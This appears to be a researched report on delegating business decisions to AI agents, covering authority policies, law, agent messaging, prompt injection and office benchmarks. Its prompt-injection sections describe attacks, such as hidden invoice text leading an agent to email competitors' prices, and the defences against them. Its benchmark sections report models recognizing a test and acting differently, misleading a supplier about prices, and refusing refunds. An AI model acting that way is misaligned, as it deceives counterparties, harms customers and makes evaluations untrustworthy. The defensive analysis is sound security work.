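A company rarely knows q in advance, and q can change when the model or the work changes. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a policy that adjusts an AI system's authority as evidence comes in. It suits decisions for which the company has both an AI recommendation and one from an established method that it trusts. The company carries out a mixture:

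decision = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × established recommendation

α is the weight the company gives to the AI system's recommendation, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (followed completely). If the AI system recommends putting 60% of a fund into shares and the established method recommends 40%, then with α = 0.25 the company puts 45% into shares.

To choose α, the policy first estimates conditions that nobody can observe directly, such as whether a market is calm or troubled. It does this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. Suppose past data imply an 80% chance of a calm market and a 20% chance of a troubled one, and the AI system's reading of today's news gives 30% and 70%. The policy multiplies the two figures for each condition, which gives 0.24 and 0.14, then rescales the results to add up to one. This gives a 63% chance of a calm market and a 37% chance of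 a troubled one, so the news raises the estimated chance of trouble, but the past data still count.

The policy then calculates a quantity called Belief-at-Risk:

BaR = H(1 + D)C

Here H measures how uncertain the estimate is, D measures how sharply it has just shifted, and C is the expected loss under those conditions. The policy picks from a fixed list of authority levels, choosing the one with the best expected result now and later after subtracting penalties, including one proportional to α × BaR. Other things being equal, the AI system loses authority when BaR rises and gains it when its evidence becomes more informative. Merely reporting more confidence does not increase its authority. A cautious company can raise the BaR penalty without changing anything else.

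Oddly, the BaR penalty disappears when the company is certain that conditions are terrible, because H is then zero, which makes BaR zero. The policy has other penalties for risk, and Dixon notes that a different formula could replace the one for BaR.

Dixon compared the policy with five simpler ones in simulated markets, using four kinds of AI system. The policy scored highest of the six when the AI was unstable, improving or high-quality. When the AI was consistently poor, a simpler policy that pulled back toward the established method did better. The score rewarded useful AI advice and penalized risky delegation, which is close to what the policy was designed to maximize. On investment returns relative to risk, the policy tied on average rank with a rule based on the AI system's stated confidence. In simulations where the AI system broke down, the portfolio's largest fall averaged 12.5%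 under the policy, compared with 35% with the AI system alone and 12% with the established method alone.

Dixon also tested the policy on a replay of real market data, with less encouraging results. The test degraded the AI system's recorded outputs and then restored them step by step. As the evidence improved, the policy handed over more authority, as intended, and α rose from 0.26 to 0.76. But the portfolio's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, fell from 1.54 to slightly below zero, so in this test the company would have earned less by handing over authority.

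The mixture suits office decisions less well than investments, because an invoice can't be partly approved. A company could instead use α to set the share of cases the agent settles alone, or the agent's value limit. It would also need to find out fairly soon whether past decisions were right, but some ledger errors are discovered only in the annual audit. The World Economic Forum wants new evidence and recorded approval before any increase in an agent's authority. A company could combine the two approaches by letting software reduce an agent's authority automatically but requiring a person to restore it.

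### Formal and real authority

In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over what gets decided. Real authority shifts to the person making the proposals when they know more than the person with the right to decide. For example, a manager who has no time to study a proposal tends to accept it, so the subordinate who wrote it has in effect made the decision.

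A person who approves everything an agent proposes is in the same position and keeps only formal authority. That authority still matters, because the person can refuse the next proposal or have the agent switched off. The person may also be blamed for decisions the agent effectively made.

A company can plant errors to find out who has real authority, which an approval rate such as the 90% that Ramp reported can't show. The World Economic Forum recommends regular exercises with cases whose correct answers are known. If a reviewer approves 27 of 30 deliberately wrong invoices, the agent has nearly all the real authority. The exercise also gives an estimate of m in the break-even formula, here 0.9. The company has to make sure nobody pays the planted invoices.

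Research that Dixon reviews found that decision makers sometimes rely too much on algorithms and sometimes too little, particularly after seeing one make a mistake. A reviewer who caught an agent in one embarrassing error might reject its good proposals for months. The agent would then have little authority in practice, whatever its profile permits.

Some authority lies outside the approval step. An agent that cuts 40 possible suppliers to a shortlist of three has ruled out 37 before anyone reviews its work, and even a careful reviewer may never hear of them. Shariff argues that agents shift power within a company toward whoever sets their goals and permissions. If a programmer tells the agent to rank suppliers by price, the purchasing manager who signs the orders may not realize that the programmer has already decided how much quality counts.

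### What the law keeps for people

Company law mostly concerns formal authority. Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, requires every director to be a human being. Japan and India have the same rule, and Germany applies it to management board members. The UK and Hong Kong allow a company to be a director of another company in some cases, but they require at least one human director. An AI system is neither a human being nor a company, so it could not be a director in any of these places.

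The best-known apparent case of an algorithm serving as a company director is Vital. In 2014 the media reported that Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, had given Vital a seat on its board and a vote on investments. According to Möslein, in *Robots in the Boardroom*, Vital never became a director under Hong Kong law, and the human directors treated it as a board member with observer status. It still helped to approve two investments. Its real authority depended on whether the directors would ever have overruled it.

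The law leaves much more room to delegate decisions below board level. Möslein, writing in about 2017, found no statute or case on delegating decisions to AI and reasoned from the rules on delegating to people. Directors may delegate tasks, but courts in New Zealand and the United States have held that they can't delegate the core of management. Swiss law is more specific and reserves three jobs for the board: setting the company's strategic goals, choosing the means to reach them and checking progress. The UK's model company rules let directors delegate to a "person or committee". That wording excludes software if read literally, but Möslein thinks the rule's purpose supports a broader reading.

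Directors must also supervise what they delegate. Möslein suggests that this may require people to double-check an AI system's decisions, and at a minimum requires directors to oversee which systems the company uses and understand broadly how they work. Rechecking every decision would defeat the purpose of an agent that settles 10,000 small invoices a year. If directors only had to choose the system carefully, limit it and monitor its results, an agent could make most of a company's routine decisions. It could even draft the strategy, provided the directors understood the draft well enough to reject it.

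Directors have a duty to inform themselves before they decide. Möslein argues that this might eventually grow into a duty to consult AI systems where those systems process information better than people do.

Other laws reserve particular acts for people. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a company listed in the United States must personally certify its financial reports, and licensed auditors must sign off on the accounts. An agent can prepare the figures in both cases, but a person must take responsibility for them.

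European data protection law restricts decisions about individuals that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. If such a decision is allowed under a contract or with the person's consent, that person can ask for a human to intervene. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to SCHUFA, a German credit agency that only supplied scores to banks. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. A lender therefore probably can't avoid the restriction by having an employee click "approve" on whatever its agent recommends.

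## How agents send messages, and how incoming text can misdirect them

An agent with no authority to make decisions can still commit its company to something, because a promise in an email may be binding even if no one approved it. An agent may also treat part of an incoming email from a supplier as an instruction and use its own valid permissions to carry it out.

### Four channels

Agents now write email, post in workplace chat, talk on the phone and exchange tasks directly with other agents. For email, an agent needs a mailbox and permission to send. In a chat program such as Slack, an administrator installs the agent as an app and chooses the channels it may use.

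In a telephone call, one program typically turns the caller's speech into text, the model writes a reply and another program speaks it, though some models take in and produce sound directly. The reply has to come almost immediately or the caller will start talking again, so nobody can approve each sentence first. The agent may also mishear "fifteen" as "fifty". A company that lets an agent handle calls therefore has to limit in advance what the agent can agree to.

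| Channel | What the agent needs | Can a person check a message first? | Who can reach the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Mailbox, permission to send | Yes | Anyone with the address |
| Workplace chat | App account, access to channels | Yes, but it slows the conversation | Staff, and outside guests in shared channels |
| Telephone | Phone number, speech software | Not in practice | Anyone who calls |
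| Agent-to-agent protocol | Published description, network address, credentials | Yes, if the task can wait | Any agent the company accepts requests from |

### When two companies' agents deal with each other

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard for communication between agents, whereas MCP connects an agent to tools and data. Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it that June to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, IBM's competing protocol merged into A2A in August 2025.

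Suppose an agent that buys label printers already knows a supplier's website. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, it can fetch the supplier's "agent card" from a fixed address on the site. This file describes what the supplier's agent can do and how to contact it. The purchasing agent requests a quotation for twelve printers, and the supplier's agent opens a task. The purchasing agent can follow the task from "submitted" to "working" to "completed", or cancel it. The supplier's agent returns the quotation as a document. The protocol doesn't require either agent to reveal its plans or tools, so the buyer sees the price but not how the supplier's agent arrived at it.

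The fixed address helps only once the buyer knows which company it wants. To find an unfamiliar supplier, the buyer's agent still needs a search engine or a directory. The supplier also writes the card that describes its own agent, so the card is not evidence that the supplier is honest.

A card describes an agent's abilities but need not state how much the agent may commit its company to. Suppose the purchasing agent may spend up to $2,000 per order, and the supplier's agent offers it twelve printers at $170 each, or $2,040. The purchasing agent has to stop because the total is $40 over its limit. A2A lets a task wait for further input, so the order can stay open while a manager decides.

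The supplier's agent has made a worse mistake by quoting $170, which is more than 10% below the list price, but the buyer can't know that this is a mistake. If the manager accepts, the supplier may have to honor the price, just as it might if a human salesperson had exceeded a private limit. Separate software that checked each quotation before it was sent would have caught the error.

*Unlocking the agent-to-agent AI opportunity* (Commonwealth Bank of Australia, 2026) advises companies to find out whose agent they are dealing with and what its operating limits are. It also recommends that contracts say who is liable for agents' mistakes, because case law has not caught up. It warns that an agent without the right constraints could book 100 flights in two minutes, before anyone noticed.

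The Linux Foundation's *A2A protocol surpasses 150 organizations lands in major cloud platforms* reports that over 150 organizations support the protocol, up from more than 50 in April 2025. That count does not measure how many tasks agents exchange. CommBank says commercial uses are only beginning to move from experiments into production.

### What a message can commit a company to

An agent can complete a contract by emailing "we accept your price." Writing "we'll pay by Friday" may not change the contract, but the supplier may turn down other work because of it. An agent that attaches the wrong price list gives away a secret, and if the file contains personal data, European law may require the company to report the breach within 72 hours. Failing to send a message can matter too, since a buyer who doesn't report defective goods in time may have to keep them.

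In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its website chatbot had given a passenger about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal rejected this and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages. The chatbot could not issue a refund or change a fare, but the airline was still liable because a reasonable customer would have believed the chatbot's answer.

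Companies have more protection when the other party knows something is wrong. *Beware the poisoned prompt* (Collard, 2026) describes how a user manipulated a car dealership's chatbot into selling a luxury vehicle for $1. A court would be unlikely to enforce that sale, because the buyer could hardly believe the dealer meant it. The dealer would find it harder to avoid honoring a 15% discount it never authorized.

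A company can let its agent send routine messages, such as a request for a missing order number, and hold any message about prices, deadlines or fault for a person to review. Software can enforce this rule reliably if the routine messages are templates with blanks. It enforces the rule less reliably on free text, because a casual phrase like "that should be fine" can concede as much as a formal acceptance.

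### Telling people that the sender is an AI

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. California has a narrower law against using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The US Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the law on robocalls, so using one to call a mobile phone usually requires the recipient's prior consent.

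An agent that signs its emails with an employee's name, as the Stockholm café's agent did, defeats the purpose of such rules and leaves the employee to answer for things they never wrote. If an employee reads an agent's draft and sends it, the employee is the sender in the ordinary sense, and few people would expect a notice.

A notice can also protect the company that sends it. Suppose every email from a purchasing agent says that an AI wrote it, that the agent can't agree to price changes and that a named manager can. A supplier that has read this will have a much harder time arguing that it relied on the agent's "yes" to a price increase.

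### How a document becomes an instruction

Prompt injection is text in a message or document that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. It works because a language model receives the company's instructions, an employee's request and a supplier's PDF as a single sequence of tokens, the short pieces into which software divides text. Developers can put markers around the PDF and train the model to treat everything between them as information. But the markers are tokens too, so the separation depends only on training, and the model may still follow an instruction in the PDF if the wording is unfamiliar.

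Programmers largely fixed a similar weakness in databases by sending commands and data separately, but language models have no equivalent separation. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, links prompt injection to six of its ten main categories of risk for agents.

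Text that misdirects an agent can arrive through any connector that returns outside material, not only through email. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) scanned 15,452 public MCP connectors for paths that could carry unsafe data from a request into a sensitive operation or from an outside source back to the model. It confirmed 118 such paths in 87 connectors. In one known flaw, text in a computer's activity log could influence the agent's next tool call. The other connectors can still expose an agent to prompt injection. One that reads email, for example, has to return whatever the email contains, even if its code has no flaws.

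### One invoice and three ingredients

Suppose an agent that handles invoices can read all the company's supplier contracts, read PDFs that suppliers send, and email suppliers when an order number is missing. A dishonest supplier sends an invoice with hidden text that asks for its competitors' prices. If the agent takes this as an instruction, it looks up the prices and emails them to the supplier. The accounting and mail systems allow this because the agent is authorized to read contracts and email known suppliers.

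The prices can leak only because the agent can read the contracts, reads suppliers' documents where outsiders can place text that misdirects it, and can send information out of the company by email or another route. Willison calls this combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication the "lethal trifecta". External communication can be easy to overlook, because a request to an outside website can also carry data.

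Meta turned this into a rule of thumb called the Agents Rule of Two, under which an agent that works without human approval should have at most two of the three properties. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* gives a version in which the third property is changing anything outside the agent, not just sending messages. This broader version suits an invoice agent better, since one that can't send email might still change a supplier's bank details. Neither version guarantees safety, because research has already shown attacks that work with only two of the properties, according to Ariel Fogel, a security researcher quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026).

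Most of the well-known examples are demonstrations by researchers. One was EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw that let hidden instructions in an email extract documents from an office assistant without the user clicking anything. But attackers are also experimenting. SC Media cites a Google study of public web pages that found pranks, attempts to manipulate search rankings and attempts to steal data. Malicious attempts rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

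### Training models to resist

Early tests understated how easily incoming text can misdirect agents. In January 2025, NIST published tests of agents that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated workplaces. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, but when a red team (people who attack a system to test it) wrote new attacks for that model, the best succeeded 81% of the time. Repeating attacks 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

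Models have since become much harder to hijack. In November 2025, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with a single strong attack and 63% with 100 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Gray Swan, the security firm that ran that test, later built another with government institutes in the UK and the United States. Its scenarios include data theft and unintended payments. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that attackers succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. Among other companies' models, the lowest success rate within 15 attempts was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

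The same model can score differently on different editions of the test. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a July score of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5. In September, after the test gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the model scored 4.8%.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure rate of about 0.05% when attacks came directly through chat, but 3.77% when they came through material the agent processed. An invoice agent mostly faces attacks through the material it processes.

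Fixed collections of attacks understate what a determined attacker can do, so Anthropic also tests with attackers that adapt. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1.

| Setting | Without injection safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, newer and stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Browser, attacks developed on an older model | 2.64% | 0% |
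| Operating a computer by its screen | 0.07% | 0.07% |

In the coding tests, every success by the stronger attacker was against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to which another safety system sends requests that look like hacking. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The stronger attacker also trained on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, an advantage real attackers seldom have. The successes still matter because customers get the whole system, including the older model.

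Agents that operate a screen have become much better at resisting prompt injection. In February 2026, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of cases, according to VentureBeat's *Prompt injection measurable security metric one AI developer publishes numbers*. In September, an attacker with 200 attempts per scenario succeeded against Fable 5.1 in two of 14 scenarios.

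*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training agents on more examples of attacks left them easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times. This kind of training can also make agents less useful, because a model that has learned to ignore instructions in documents may not follow the steps in an attached procedure when an employee asks it to.

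### Filters

A filter is separate software that inspects text before it reaches the model, or actions before they are carried out. One common type gives each incoming text a risk score and rejects those that score above a threshold. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more legitimate invoices, which someone then has to deal with by hand.

*AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences with attacks that a second AI model kept rewriting to get past them. PIGuard, a purpose-built filter, stopped every attack whose wording stayed the same when it protected an agent using GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, but the rewritten attacks succeeded 28% of the time. Simpler methods, such as repeating the user's request after the retrieved text or putting separators around that text, depend even more on the model responding as intended.

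Anthropic combines a filter on incoming text with another that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. The 0% browser result came from using both filters, tested on 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. With only the incoming filter, the stronger coding attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Filters also take time and computing power. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of defences, found that 33 of the 41 defences it covered added computation beyond what the agent used.

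### Removing an ingredient

Removing an agent's access to private data, its exposure to untrusted text or its ability to send information out gives protection that doesn't depend on the model's behavior. This protection has no general success rate, because it depends on whether the company has really closed the route. It also stops the agent from doing part of its job. SC Media observes that pilot projects have failed because companies restricted their agents so much that the agents became useless.

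A company can sometimes remove just the dangerous part of an ingredient. In the invoice example, the company could let the agent see only the contracts and invoices of the supplier it is currently dealing with. The dishonest supplier could then obtain little beyond its own records, and the agent could still ask about order numbers. The agent would be worse at noticing that another supplier charges less, but a different agent that never reads incoming documents could compare prices. Restricting email to addresses on the supplier list wouldn't help, because the dishonest supplier is on the list.

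The Rule of Two also allows an agent to have all three properties if a person approves its actions. This is practical for an occasional email to a new recipient, but with hundreds of messages a day, reviewers tire and the check weakens, as already happens with other approval steps.

### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

Some designs assume that an injection will sometimes fool the model, so they keep it from changing which steps the agent takes. In CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, one model sees only the employee's request and writes a plan. A second model, which has no tools, reads the supplier's invoice and returns values such as the amount due. Fixed software then carries out the plan and checks each action against company policy. Text in the invoice might still falsify the amount, but it can't add a step that emails a price list.

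CaMeL's designers reported in 2025 that it completed 77% of tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office work, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. The drop is largest on tasks where the next step depends on what the agent reads, and most of the defences in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* can't support such tasks. For example, if a supplier replies that half the order is out of stock and offers a substitute, the original plan may have no step for that. According to a 2026 SC Media article, no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL or similar designs.

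Progent, a more flexible defense, limits which tools the agent may call and with what inputs, and uses a model to write those limits and update them as the work proceeds. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested it with an open-weight model on simulated applications. In a workplace chat application, attacks on the unprotected agent succeeded 58% of the time. With Progent, attacks designed to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time on average across the applications. Those attacks followed a single handwritten template, so a more inventive attacker might do better. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed, from 47.5% to 20.8% in the chat application and from 56.3% to 28.5% in another set of office tasks, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls.

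The payment design that Gong and colleagues proposed applies the same principle. The model fills in a form, and other software authorizes the payment. Such designs suit payments well because a payment has few fields and a company can write rules for each, whereas a reply to a customer's complaint has no comparable structure.

### Persuading a purchasing agent

A seller can mislead a purchasing agent without giving it any instruction. If the seller falsely claims on a product page that a printer lasts ten years, the agent may choose that printer. A filter that looks for instructions would find none, and a design like CaMeL would carry out the planned step, "buy the best printer", but buy the wrong one. *AttriGuard* (2026), which tests whether outside text caused a tool call, does not cover attacks that only change what an agent writes, or cases where the user told the agent to follow outside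 content.

An agent's habits can also benefit honest sellers. In late 2025, Microsoft researchers built a simulated market called Magentic Marketplace and found that every model they tested strongly favored the first offer it received. Replying quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering a better product. Newer models may have less of this bias, and a company can avoid the problem by having software collect several offers before the agent sees any. It can also make the agent use evidence that sellers don't write, such as the company's own repair records.

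Negotiation between agents inherently combines the three ingredients. The purchasing agent has access to the highest price its company will pay, reads messages from the seller and has to reply. The seller's agent could simply ask what that price is. It is safer to keep the limit out of the model's context and have separate software accept or reject each offer. The seller could still find the limit by making many offers at slightly different prices, so the software should also cap the number of offers.

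### Permanent flaw or manageable rate

Fogel calls prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem because models cannot reliably enforce different levels of trust within one sequence of tokens. On this view, training and filters make attacks rarer but don't remove their cause. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

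Schneier, a security researcher, accepts that prevention is impossible in the general case but says that blocking is getting much better in specific cases. A reader of his blog disputed the general claim, objecting that the paper behind it concerned users who attack a model directly, and that a different architecture might separate trusted from untrusted text. The objection seems logically right, because the weakness belongs to models that mix all text in one sequence, and nobody has proved that a useful model must work that way. For now, though, companies have to use existing models, which do mix text this way.

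The case for reducing the success rate of injection attacks through engineering rests on results such as The Decoder's report that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Willison describes an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 that withstood 6,000 attempts to extract a secret. This would suggest a true success rate below about 0.05% only if the attempts were a random sample of attacks. They were not, and a more skillful attacker might succeed on the first try. Willison still advises against using agents where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

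Much of the disagreement is about what counts as solved. Suppose a company receives 40 hostile documents a year and its agent falls for 0.1% of them. An attack would then succeed once every 25 years on average. If the most an attacker could take is $2,000, the expected loss is $80 a year, which most companies would accept. At 3.77%, OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, it would be about $3,000 a year. If a successful attack could expose a customer database at a cost of $5 million, the expected loss would be $200,000 a year even at the 0.1% rate. A company can therefore lower its risk by restricting what the agent can reach, without waiting for a better model.

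These rates come from different tests, and real attacks may be weaker or stronger than the ones tested. Companies already face a similar risk from their staff, since clerks sometimes pay fake invoices, though an invoice that fools one clerk may not fool the next. But text that hijacks one agent will probably work on many others that run on the same model. Anthropic points out that an attacker can email the same message to a thousand inboxes without choosing a target.

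## How reliably agents complete long office work

An agent that never meets a hostile supplier can still make ordinary mistakes, and a long job gives it more chances to make one. Suppose an agent needs 100 steps to close a month's accounts, such as opening a bank statement, matching a payment or posting a correction. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and a failure at one step has no effect on the others, the chance that all 100 succeed is

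0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

If closing a month's books takes 100 steps and an agent makes an error in one step in 100, it would close the books without an error in only 37% of months. If the agent or the accounting software catches and repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in 1,000 leaves an error. The chance of a clean month is then 0.999^100, or 90%. For a job of 1,000 steps, the chance of finishing without an error would fall back to 37%.

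### Where the calculation goes wrong

Real errors are rarely independent, because one mistake often causes the next. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet that managed a simulated vending machine. In its shortest run, about 18 simulated days, the agent wrongly concluded that its orders had arrived, and its attempts to restock the machine failed because there was nothing to stock. That mistake led it to look for a support team that did not exist, email a notice that the business was closing, and later protest about fees charged after the closure.

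Errors that cluster like this can make the share of perfect jobs higher than the formula predicts. Suppose 20% of steps fail in one job out of 20, and none fail in the other 19. The average failure rate is still 1% per step, but 95% of jobs are perfect instead of the predicted 37%. The other 5% contain many errors, which is dangerous unless the company can recognize those jobs. If it can, the clustering is an advantage.

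Having a different model check an agent's work may help less than one would hope, because the checker may be prone to the same errors. Toloka, a company that sells data for training and testing AI, examined cases in which models from two different labs failed the same task. The two models shared at least one identical error 71% of the time, against a baseline of 30%. Toloka attributes this to common blind spots in how agents read company policies.

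The formula also assumes that any error makes the task fail, but agents can recover from many errors in office work, such as opening the wrong folder.

### Simulated offices and customers

Because the formula is crude, researchers measure whole jobs instead. *TheAgentCompany* (2024) tests agents in a small simulated software company with its own internal websites. According to *TheMCPCompany* (2025), the company has project-management software, a code store, a chat program and a file store, and AI models play the agent's colleagues. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) counts 175 tasks in areas including software engineering, personnel, finance and administration, and criticizes the finance coverage as cursory. A script checks each task at several points and gives partial credit. The best agent completed 24% of the tasks in the first version of *TheAgentCompany*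 and 30% in a 2025 revision.

Current models do better on office tests, though the tests have changed too. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, the leading models have improved quickly but still score only a little over half. A comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists November 2026 scores of 53.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 51.4% for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5.1, released in September, had scored 31.4%.

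Office work is harder for agents when it involves talking to people. *CRMArena-Pro* (2025) tested agents on software that companies use to track customers and sales. The models it tested are now out of date. The leading agents succeeded about 58% of the time when one message contained the whole request, but only about 35% when they had to get the details through a conversation. They were best at carrying out set workflows, where the top agents passed 83% of single-message tasks. They were poor at recognizing confidential information. Telling them to protect it helped, but often made them worse at the task.

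*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has an agent handle customer service for a shop or an airline. An AI model plays the customer, and the agent must follow the company's written policy while using tools to look up and change records. The shop version has 500 customers, 50 products, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which can change records (*CAST*, 2026). Its 115 tasks include cancellations, returns and exchanges.

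The scoring compares the final state of the company's database with the correct one. An agent fails if it tells a customer that a refund is on its way but never issues it. In 2024, even leading agents, such as one using GPT-4o, succeeded on fewer than half the tasks.

Later editions added telecommunications, banking and voice calls. *SEATauBench* (2026) uses versions of the shop and airline tasks that other researchers had corrected. Errors in the original tasks may therefore have caused some early failures, and comparing today's scores with those from 2024 would somewhat overstate progress.

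### Succeeding every time

Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. If the agent succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. The result is then averaged over all tasks. For an agent that succeeds in six trials out of eight, the average success rate is 75%, but pass^2 is 15/28, or about 54%, and pass^8 is zero. On the shop tasks, the 2024 agents succeeded on all eight attempts less than 25% of the time.

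Two agents with the same average success rate can be very different to work with. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every attempt will get all eight attempts at a task right only 17% of the time, a measure called pass^8. An agent that is always right on 80% of tasks and always wrong on the rest has a pass^8 of 80%. *SEATauBench* measures consistency by dividing the repeated-success rate by the average, which would give about 0.21 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

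A company can safely give authority only to the predictable agent. The company can find out which kinds of invoice that agent always gets right, let it post those, and send the rest to a bookkeeper. The erratic agent can get any kind of invoice wrong, so the bookkeeper has to check everything or accept that one posting in five is wrong. A company can use an agent's average success rate to estimate how much work it might save, but should look for repeated success on one kind of task when choosing which decisions the agent can take alone.

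Recent coding tests suggest that current models' failures are fairly predictable, tending to recur on the same tasks. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) ran Claude Fable 5.1 three times on each of 21 programming tasks. The model passed 58 of the 63 runs and solved 20 of the tasks at least once. The remaining task accounted for three of the five failures, so the model passed either 18 or 19 tasks on all three tries. If the failures had been scattered at random, the expected number would have been about 16.

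Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* describes a VentureBeat test with a similar pattern. Claude Fable 5.2 got three attempts at each of five planted bugs and passed 10 of the 15. Three of its five failures were on one bug, in which two faults hid each other, and none of the other three models solved that bug either. Both tests are small and involve code, where an agent can run its program to see whether it works. An invoice agent usually can't test a posting that way.

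Eight attempts are also too few to prove that an agent is dependable, because an agent that succeeds only 95% of the time has a 66% chance of passing all eight.

Partial credit can hide how rarely an agent completes a whole task correctly. Agentpedia reports Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5 on a test of legal work from Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms. The model met 92% of the criteria on average, but met all of them on only 17% of tasks. Most of the drafts were nearly right, but a lawyer would still have to read each one to find the missing part, and reading is a large share of the work.

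### A simulated year in business

Most office tests consist of separate tasks, but in a business, earlier decisions affect later ones. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year. It finds suppliers on the internet, orders by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business and customers demand refunds. The score is the average final bank balance over several runs.

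A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. If each message were an independent step with a 99.9% chance of success, only 5% of 3,000-message runs would be free of errors. Good agents still make money because a bad order costs them some profit and they can order differently next time.

Scores on Vending-Bench have risen fast. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) shows xAI's models improving from $35 with Grok 4.3 to $10,537 with Grok 4.7. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with $15,515, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy would make roughly $63,000, so the best agent earns about a quarter of what it could.

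Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th with $9,628. It recognized the test and recalled details from the paper about it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible setup and customers' complaints as test questions. It also placed small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts, and paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks the model's caution explains only part of the poor result. Because the model responded to events as parts of a test, its score may not be a reliable guide to how it would run a real shop.

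A bank balance also doesn't show how the agent earned the money. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 lowered the prices it had been paying by about 21% and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts. GPT-6 Sol, which averaged $14,428, kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for. Grok 4.7 refused most customers' refund requests. A real company would get complaints and possibly lawsuits for this behavior, but neither reduces the score.

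Simple software can still beat agents at part of this work. *AutoVend* (2026) tested five agents on running a network of vending machines that share a warehouse and cost money each time they are restocked. Four of the five did worse than a program that followed fixed rules for managing stock. A company with a problem this regular should probably use such a program to set order quantities and an agent to handle the emails.

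### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on real projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including architecture, graphic design, video, audio, data analysis and web apps. Its researchers come mostly from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company. The Decoder reports 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the agent passes if a judge rates its work at least as good (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*).

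| Date | Best agent | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best at launch | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Some of the rise to 15.8% came from improvements the Center for AI Safety had made to the software around the models for that round. The latest jump is still large. Fable 5.1 had scored 17.9%, and in the same November table Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%.

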